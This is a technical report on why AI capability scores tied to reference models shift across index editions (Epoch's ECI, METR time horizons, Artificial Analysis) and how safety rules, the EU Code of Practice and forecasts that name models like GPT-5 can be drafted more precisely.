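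Another solution is to renew the reference set regularly. In its main experiments, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* uses seven or eight models from one half-year as references for those released in the next, and keeps the difficulty of each test question fixed between periods. The references are then similar to the new models, and most will still be available. But each renewal adds error to comparisons across periods. If each renewal has an independent standard error of 1 point, the total after three years, or six renewals, would be about 2.4 points (√6). The scale also loses its familiar name, and "level with the models of early 2026" means much less to most readers than "GPT-5 level".

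### Whether preserved weights give outsiders access

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its past models for the long term and hopes to make those models publicly available again. It acknowledges that when models are retired, researchers lose access to ones they need for comparative studies. Preservation alone doesn't give outside evaluators access, so they can't currently use the preserved weights to fill the gaps in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record.

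Anthropic could load the retired model again for a few days and run new benchmarks on it. That would be far cheaper than serving it to customers all year, and a few new results could replace a long chain of comparisons through intermediate models. Outsiders would have to trust the results unless Anthropic let them run or supervise the tests.

In some cases, developers may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through the company's sales team. OpenAI gives no price and doesn't guarantee that it will agree, so an evaluator who wants to keep GPT-5 as a reference should ask before December.

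## What to do when the reference model is retested or the index recalculated

A model's score can change when an index is recalculated, even if the model stays the same. DeepSeek published the weights of its May 2025 version of R1, a reasoning model, so anyone with a copy can still run the same model that evaluators tested. Yet its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 139.7 in autumn 2025 to 142.0 in September 2026, equal to about two months of progress at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so any of them can change when it refits the index. Each refit produces a new edition, and someone who compares scores from different editions can overestimate or underestimate progress.

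### The same models in three editions

The first column of scores in the table below comes from the early edition that Epoch AI published in autumn 2025. The second comes from Epoch AI's study of whether progress had accelerated, which used data to December 2025, and the third comes from the scores of 1 September 2026. Brackets give the reasoning setting where the edition names one ("64k" means a limit of about 64,000 tokens of reasoning).

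| Model | Autumn 2025 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.4 | 140.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.2 (64k) | 141.6 (64k) | 141.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.7 | 141.7 | 142.0 |
| o3 | 144.3 (high) | 146.8 (high) | 147.1 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 147.4 | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 146.2 | 145.8 |
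| o3-pro | – | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (medium) | 150.0 (high) | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 (xhigh) | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |

Most of these shifts are small compared with the uncertainty. Every autumn score in the table except Kimi K2's is inside the December edition's 90% interval for the same model. But small shifts can reverse a ranking. Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the December edition and a quarter of a point behind it in September.

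Other conclusions still hold after a refit. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. In the September edition, its lead ends with Claude 3 Opus, which scores only 0.3 points higher. The first GPT-4 Turbo, released earlier, scores 0.2 points too low to end it. A slightly different refit could therefore make the lead anything from 10 to 13 months. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months, so GPT-4's would still be the longest.

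### Four reasons for a changed score

The simplest reason for a change in a reference model's score is that someone has tested the model again, or on more benchmarks. The score of Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, rose by 5.5 points between autumn and December 2025. Three models that started within 0.3 points of it (GPT-4.1 mini, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash) rose by less than 0.7. A change to the whole scale would have moved all four by similar amounts, so most of Kimi K2's rise probably came from new test results for that model.

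New results for other models can also change a model's score. Suppose a model got 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, which puts it about 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If newly tested models do worse on that benchmark than expected, the refit may raise its difficulty by a point, which raises the first model's estimate from that benchmark by the same amount. If the model also has nine equally informative results that stay the same, its overall score rises by about a tenth of a point.

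This probably happened to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic shut it down in October 2025, but its score still rose from 134.1 in the December edition to 134.3 in the September one. The effect on rankings is usually slight. When Epoch AI added sparsely tested models from before 2023 to its December data, Claude 3 Haiku moved furthest, from 97th to 102nd place, and at most one other model moved more than one place.

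A third reason is that someone corrects a benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems in four tiers. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version followed on 12 June. It addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version but kept similar rankings.

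Some models have results only on the old version. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how the index uses them. Since 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, the highest score a model could fairly earn was 57%, and the index divides old scores by 0.57. When a model has taken both versions, only the new result counts. In the early edition's data, GPT-5 solved 25% of these problems at medium effort and Grok 4 solved 12%. Dividing by 0.57 gives 44% and 21%:

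$$\ln\frac{0.25}{0.75}-\ln\frac{0.12}{0.88}=0.89,\qquad \ln\frac{0.44}{0.56}-\ln\frac{0.21}{0.79}=1.08$$

With the same slope, this benchmark would put GPT-5 about 20% further ahead of Grok 4 than before. The correction assumes that models never got credit for faulty problems. If they sometimes gave the listed answer anyway, dividing by 0.57 overstates their ability.

METR's time horizons are now among the index's benchmarks too, so METR's own revisions can affect it. The list has grown from 39 benchmarks in the early edition to 59, counting the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. (The figure of 41 quoted earlier, from the *Overview*, probably describes a different edition.)

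The last reason is a new statistical method. The index originally used least squares, which picks the values that minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores. It now uses the Bayesian method described earlier. Epoch AI still used 500 bootstrap samples to analyse the 1 September 2026 data, but its *Methodology* page described the Bayesian method by 1 December, so the switch seems to have happened between those dates.

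A new method can change index scores without new data by weighing errors differently. Suppose scores on a benchmark typically miss the fitted curve by 10 percentage points near 50%, and a model predicted to get 98% gets 95%. Under least squares, this 3-point miss counts the same as it would anywhere else on the curve. Under the Bayesian model, a typical miss at 98% is only about 2.8 points, so this one counts as much as an 11-point miss near 50%.

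The published score is also now an average over many Bayesian draws instead of a single best fit, which can change the score when the uncertainty is lopsided. In the September edition, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. If the draws have the same long upper tail, their average will probably be higher than the best fit.

Epoch AI has also tightened its rule for including a model. A model used to need any four benchmark scores, but it now needs four between 10% and 90%. Dropping models changes the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks they were tested on, which changes the scores of the remaining models.

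### What "GPT-5 = 150" has meant

GPT-5 has stayed at 150 in every edition, but the meaning of "GPT-5" has changed twice. It meant the model at medium effort in the early edition and at high effort in the December edition, and it now means the model's best result on each benchmark at any effort.

The news site Aigazine reported the change to best results in about March 2026. Its article isn't a careful source, since it places GPT-4 between 110 and 120, but the date is plausible because the December table still names a single setting for GPT-5 and several other models.

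The move from medium to high effort had little effect by itself. In the early edition, GPT-5 at high effort was 19.63 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rescaling the index to make that gap 20 points would raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 139.22 to 139.39, which is 0.17 of the 2.41 points it gained by December.

No other change in the anchors could explain the rest on its own. Moving GPT-5 alone would change every model's distance from the lower anchor by the same percentage, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's distance grew by 26% while Gemini 2.5 Pro's shrank slightly.

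The effect of the best-result rule is harder to isolate. It may have lowered the scores of other strong models that have only one setting by favouring GPT-5, which evaluators have tested at several effort levels. That may help explain why o3-pro, which the tables list without a choice of effort, fell from 148.8 to 147.5. But the May 2025 version of R1 is also listed without one, and its score rose slightly.

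Because the anchor's meaning has changed, a claim that a model reached "GPT-5 level" needs the edition as well as the score.

### METR's revised time horizons

METR's scale uses minutes of human work and has no anchor model, but refitting it still changes the results. In METR's original series, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, a ratio of about 25. In a new series, TH1.1, METR (2026) lowered GPT-4's horizon by 35% to 3.5 minutes and raised GPT-5's by 55% to 214 minutes, which increased the ratio to 61.

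METR had changed both its tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It also moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

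To find out which change mattered more, METR ran some models in both ways. The results for o3 form a complete comparison, in minutes:

| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new. Switching to the new software lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and barely affected it on the new ones. METR concluded that the task changes and random variation between runs explain most of the revisions. The new software can't have caused the fall in GPT-4's horizon, because METR ran GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software before the model became unavailable.

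METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others, and it didn't rerun GPT-3. That makes it easy to mix old and new estimates by accident. In the original series, GPT-3's horizon was 9 seconds and GPT-4's was 36 times as long. Dividing GPT-4's new horizon by GPT-3's old one gives only 23. GPT-5's new horizon is 61 times GPT-4's, so a reader who compared 61 with 23 would conclude that the jump to GPT-5 was far larger than the jump to GPT-4. But nobody knows what GPT-3 would have scored on the new tasks.

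METR joined the two series to estimate a trend since 2019, using old values for models from before 2023. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, although the new data shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. This revision doesn't show in the joined series because the lower scores for GPT-4 make early progress look slower, while the higher scores for recent models make later progress look faster.

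Just over a month after publishing TH1.1, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. METR (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made each model's success rate appear to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For strong models, this inflated the 50% horizon. Suppose the data show that a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. The formula for its 50% horizon is

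$$h_{50}=h_{80}\times4^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the steepness of the curve. With β = 1, the 50% horizon is 240 minutes. If the penalty reduces β to 0.9, it becomes 280 minutes, although the model succeeded just as often. For weak models, which fail most of the longer tasks, the same penalty tends to shorten the 50% horizon.

The correction on 3 March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The January table's ratio of 61 between GPT-5's horizon and GPT-4's is therefore probably too high. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the ratio would be 49.

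Further revisions are likely. METR found that giving all models the same curve steepness predicted results on held-out tasks better than estimating the steepness separately for each model. METR estimates that this change would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut it to about 7. Both figures are within METR's wide uncertainty interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method.

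METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* separates the two series and lists changes by date, so it is easy to cite an edition correctly. But one answer on the page still gives GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes, a value from the old series.

### An index with version numbers and no anchor models

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines test results using weights the company chooses, and the index as a whole has no anchor model. The company changes the index in numbered versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, eight months after version 4. For the new version, the company dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and added AA-Briefcase, the test of office work described earlier, and GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. It doubled the weight of private tests to 40% because these are harder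 for developers to train for. It also corrected the marking of several other tests.

Changes to an index can move every model's score at once. If a model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and scores 25% on the test that replaces it, and each test has a weight of 10%, its index score falls by 6.5 points even though the model is no worse. So when Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, that difference is valid only for version 4.2 of the index.

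Within one version of the Artificial Analysis index, testing a new model doesn't change most existing scores, because a percentage on a fixed test doesn't depend on which other models took it. The exceptions are tests scored by ratings, which the company re-anchored in version 4.2 to make them more stable as it adds models. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, and a new version number marks each change.

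Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index change slightly with each refit, but they have no version number. The changes are harder to notice because the anchor models' scores stay fixed. A reader who sees GPT-5 at 150 in two editions may assume the rest of the scale is unchanged.

### How to use scores from different editions

Anyone who reports or maintains such scores can avoid most of these problems in four steps.

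1. Give the version of the index, or the date of the data if it has no version, and keep a copy of the file.
2. Take every score in a comparison from the same edition.
3. When a new edition comes out, replace the whole series, including the old models, and recalculate any trends or gaps.
4. When changing an index, publish old and new scores for the same models, and change the data and the method separately.

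The second step matters even for simple comparisons. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 in the September edition, which is 20.7 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in that edition and 23.3 points above its autumn 2025 score. Mixing the editions would overstate the gain by 2.6 points, equivalent to more than two months of progress.

A gap is easier to update when it is compared to the gap between two named models. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models at 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A reader of the September edition can look up those two models and find that their gap is now 8.7 points.

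For the fourth step, an index's maintainers can first run the old and new methods on the same data to measure the effect of the method, then add the new data to measure its effect. METR's table for o3 is a good example because it also shows that the effect of new software depended on the tasks.

Sometimes a reader needs a score that exists only in an old edition. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, scored 136.4 in autumn 2025 but is missing from the September 2026 table. Both editions put the anchors at 130 and 150, so a reader going by the anchors alone would leave the old score unchanged. Allowing for GPT-5's change from medium to high effort would add only 0.1 points.

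Models with similar scores are a better guide. Ten other models appear in both editions, have only one setting in the early table, and scored within two points of the distilled model there. Nine of them rose by between 0.75 and 1.68 points, and the tenth, Kimi K2, rose by 5.7. The median rise is 1.1, which gives a converted score of 137.6. The average rise gives 138.0, which is higher because of Kimi K2's unusual rise.

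A simple check is to estimate each of the ten models' September scores by adding the median rise of the other nine to its earlier score. The estimates are within 0.6 points of the actual score for nine models, but Kimi K2's is 4.6 points too low. A conversion can allow for changes to the scale, but it can't predict the results of new tests of the model. The same adjustment is also unsuitable for scores around 146, where Grok 4 rose by 1.0 points between these editions and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 0.4.

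## Writing rules and forecasts that name a model

An error of a point or two in a reference model's score seldom matters to a casual reader, but it can matter a great deal when a rule or forecast depends on the comparison. A company might have to stop training, or a forecaster might turn out wrong, only because someone used a different snapshot, test or edition.

### A pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4"

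On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They also wanted outside experts to audit the safety rules that laboratories would write during the pause. But they didn't specify a test for "more powerful than GPT-4" or say who would apply it.

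A laboratory would have had to make the comparison before training a system, when it had no scores to compare. It could have used training compute as a substitute, but OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's, and Aschenbrenner's later estimate covers a fivefold range. After training, the answer would have depended on which version of GPT-4 the laboratory used. Llama 3-70B, for example, scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the June 2023 version but lower than the March 2023 version. The letter most naturally refers to the March version, the only one that existed when it appeared, but OpenAI shut that version down in March 2026.

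The letter was a request without legal force. As a permanent rule, it would have become outdated, since most new models from leading developers now exceed GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* names no model. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

### From o1 to o3 in four weeks

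OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A model reaches Critical, the highest threshold for AI self-improvement, if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also reaches Critical if, for several months, it causes "a generational model improvement (e.g., from OpenAI o1 to OpenAI o3)" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The framework gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

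The pace of progress in the example depends heavily on which dates are used. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, announced o3 with test results 15 days later, on 20 December, and released o3 on 16 April 2025, about 19 weeks after o1. Measured from o1's release to o3's announcement, the example of normal progress was already faster than the pace that is supposed to signal danger. Development time would be a better measure, but only OpenAI knows it.

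On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, o3 is 4.4 points above o1. Gaining that much every four weeks would amount to 57 points a year, four times the frontier's recent rate of 14. If "several months" means three, scores would rise about 14 points before the threshold was met, more than the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI calls this definition a lagging indicator. The research-scientist definition is meant to give earlier warning, but it includes no numbers.

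*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on GreaterWrong, objects that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or "several months", and has no measure for comparing progress across releases. It also argues that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive a threshold, noting that Anthropic used a twofold one. It proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months.

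The objection about measurement seems right, because "e.g." lets OpenAI choose a different pair of models. The proposed replacement would be clearer but isn't usable yet, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours and few of METR's tasks take people as long as eight hours. A rule based on time horizons would also have to specify which version of METR's estimates it uses, since METR revises them.

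OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group can use "holistic judgment", so a benchmark result doesn't determine the outcome. If the model has reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its own Critical standard, so it also decides when the halt can end.

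The framework has no provision for changes to o1 or o3. OpenAI can still retest both models after it withdraws them from customers, but outsiders would have to rely on old scores or OpenAI's own tests.

OpenAI had begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A later version may not keep the o1-to-o3 wording, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

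### Measuring acceleration with an index

A capability index could supply the measure of progress that OpenAI's threshold lacks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic uses its own version of one such index, the ECI, to check whether progress is accelerating.

An acceleration is a change in the rate of progress, and the ratio of two rates doesn't depend on the scale's origin or unit. The choice of anchor models therefore can't create an apparent acceleration, as long as every score in the series uses the same anchors.

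An error in the newest model's score can make progress seem to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a company's best model has gained 7 points every half-year, and the newest gains 10. Its pace seems to have risen from 14 points a year to 20. If the newest score is 2 points too high, the real pace is 16. New models have the fewest test results, so errors of this size are most likely when the company has to decide whether progress has sped up. The choice of starting date for the faster period can also create a false acceleration. The search that Ho and colleagues used found an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

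A rule that refers to "the ECI" also has to specify whose version applies. Outsiders can check a company's own version only if the company publishes the underlying results.

### "Safe reference models" in the European Union

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) uses reference models more carefully than the other texts do. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most advanced models, whose developers must assess *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer that signs can do less of this work for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. In particular, it doesn't have to arrange tests by independent outside evaluators.

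A model can be a safe reference for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models.
2. The developer making the comparison knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for any model where it has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
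3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

GPT-5 came out four weeks after the cut-off date, so OpenAI could use it as a reference only after a full assessment. OpenAI could use o3 without a full assessment if the other two conditions held. A rival could hardly use either model, because it doesn't have the weights.

The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario or have known differences that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks", "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

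The Code doesn't specify how large a negligible margin is, though its size largely determines which models pass. Suppose a developer runs ten independent benchmarks on a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference. With no margin, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher on each benchmark, so it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. A margin of one standard error of the difference raises that chance to 18%, and a margin of two to 79%.

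Developers must also allow for measurement error and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The safety margin makes the test harder to pass, while the negligible margin makes it easier. A sensible way to combine them is to fix a small limit in advance and require the upper end of the interval for each difference to be below it, as in the equivalence tests described earlier. If two models each answer half of 850 questions correctly, the upper end of the 90% interval for the difference is 4 percentage points. The developer would then need to justify a limit above 4 points or ask more questions.

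The developer makes the comparison first, and the AI Office can assess whether it complied. If the reference model loses its safe status, for instance because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Retirement alone doesn't appear to remove that status, and a developer that uses its own model as the reference can keep the weights and run new tests. But the provisions don't mention dated snapshots, so a developer should record which version it assessed.

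The first condition also seems to prevent the standard from rising gradually. If each new model could be slightly more capable than the last and then become the next reference, ten one-point increases would add up to ten points without a full assessment. But a model released after July 2025 can become a reference only after completing the full process, which presumably excludes any model that skipped parts of it.

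The European Commission was still offering the Code for signature in September 2026. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular updates, for example every two years, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. On that schedule, the first update would be due in mid-2027.

### Named models, compute and tasks

The main reason to name a model in a rule is that people already have experience with it. After millions of people have used a model for a year, regulators have some evidence about the harm it does. They can then infer that a weaker model of the same kind is probably no worse, without knowing exactly which capabilities are dangerous. This supports the EU's use of a named model to identify models that need less scrutiny. It gives less support to a pause on everything above GPT-4, because a good safety record for GPT-4 doesn't show that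 a slightly better model is unsafe.

One advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But as training becomes more efficient, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model. If the compute needed falls 6-fold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model equal to one that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 3 × 10²³ two years later, far below the threshold. The threshold can also include too many models. The Code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ within a few years. They suggested that the Commission explore thresholds based on capability.

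A task threshold is closest to the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Retiring a model doesn't affect that definition, but applying it takes time and judgment. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. The company reached its conclusion two weeks later, after further tests.

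Some rules use people or a date as the reference point. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Nobody can withdraw such a reference point, but evaluators have to decide which people to test and, for a past date, work out what they could have done then.

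These methods work best at different stages. A regulator can use compute to decide which models need testing, tasks to decide which ones are dangerous, and a named model to excuse those that add little to a known risk. The EU's rules already combine compute with a named model.

### A forecast stated in index points

Suppose a forecasting question reads, "Will any model released by 31 December 2026 score at least 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?" Epoch AI's trend line puts the frontier at about 170 on that date, so a small change to the scale could decide the answer. Revising GPT-5's position by one point, as in the earlier example, would lower a model at 170 to 168.1 and change the answer from yes to no.

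The question could be reworded to whether any model will lead GPT-5 by at least as much as GPT-5 leads the June 2024 version of Sonnet. On the present scale the two versions are equivalent, since both leads are 20 points. But the answer to the reworded question would stay the same if Epoch AI chose different anchors. The switch to the October version of Sonnet described earlier, for example, would bring the original threshold nearly four months closer, because 170 on the new scale would equal only 165.7 on the old one.

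Rewording the question doesn't help if Epoch AI re-estimates the distance between Sonnet and GPT-5, because both versions depend on that distance. The question therefore has to specify which edition will settle it. The first edition of 2027 would be a poor choice, since a model released in late December might have only a few results, and Kimi K2 gained 5.5 points between the first two editions that included it. An edition from the end of March would give evaluators three months to test the newest models. The question should also specify which edition to use if Epoch AI publishes none by then, such as the last one before the deadline.

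### Redrafting a vague clause

Consider a company that makes this promise:

> We will commission an external safety review before releasing any model significantly more capable than GPT-5.

The company could argue about almost every word after "releasing". A more precise version might read:

1. **Reference.** "GPT-5" means the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07, with the score of 150 that it has in Epoch AI's index data of 1 September 2026. That score counts its best result on each benchmark at any reasoning effort.
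2. **Test.** An independent evaluator will run the exact version that we plan to release, at the highest reasoning effort available to customers, on at least eight benchmarks from that edition on which it scores between 10% and 90%. The evaluator will estimate the model's score using the benchmark difficulties and slopes in Annex A.
3. **Margin.** We will commission a review unless the upper end of the 90% interval for that score is 155 or lower.
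4. **Later editions.** Changes to the index after 1 September 2026 do not affect this test. We may adopt a new edition only after the evaluator has published old and new scores for the same ten models and set an equivalent limit.
5. **Fallback.** The retirement of GPT-5 does not affect this test. If the evaluator cannot complete the test for any reason, we will commission a review.
6. **Decision.** The evaluator will decide whether the model passes and will publish the results.

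The five-point margin equals about four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. Because the rule uses the upper end of the interval, the company can't avoid a review by testing a model badly. On Epoch AI's published intervals, GPT-5.1 would pass because its upper end is 150.8. Qwen3-Max scores only 143.8 but would need a review because its interval extends to 157.8.

The company can improve a model's chance of passing by paying for more tests. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model's expected score near 50% rises by 2.5 percentage points for each point of capability. If actual scores typically differ from expected scores by 10 percentage points, one benchmark measures capability with a standard error of about 4 points. With eight such benchmarks and independent errors, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, so a model passes if its estimated capability is no higher than about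 152.7. With sixteen benchmarks, the limit rises to 153.4. These figures treat the difficulties and slopes in Annex A as exact, which makes the intervals somewhat too narrow.

The annex has to contain those values and the exact test settings, because Epoch AI may later change or remove its files. The clause can then be applied without access to GPT-5. As models improve, they will score below 90% on fewer of the old benchmarks, and eventually every new frontier model will need a review under the fallback. That is reasonable, since a model that saturates most of these benchmarks is probably much more capable than GPT-5.

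An overall score can still miss a sharp improvement in one dangerous skill. A model could score 151 on the index and be far better than GPT-5 at breaking into computer systems. The company should therefore add a separate task threshold for each dangerous skill and require a review if the model reaches any of them.
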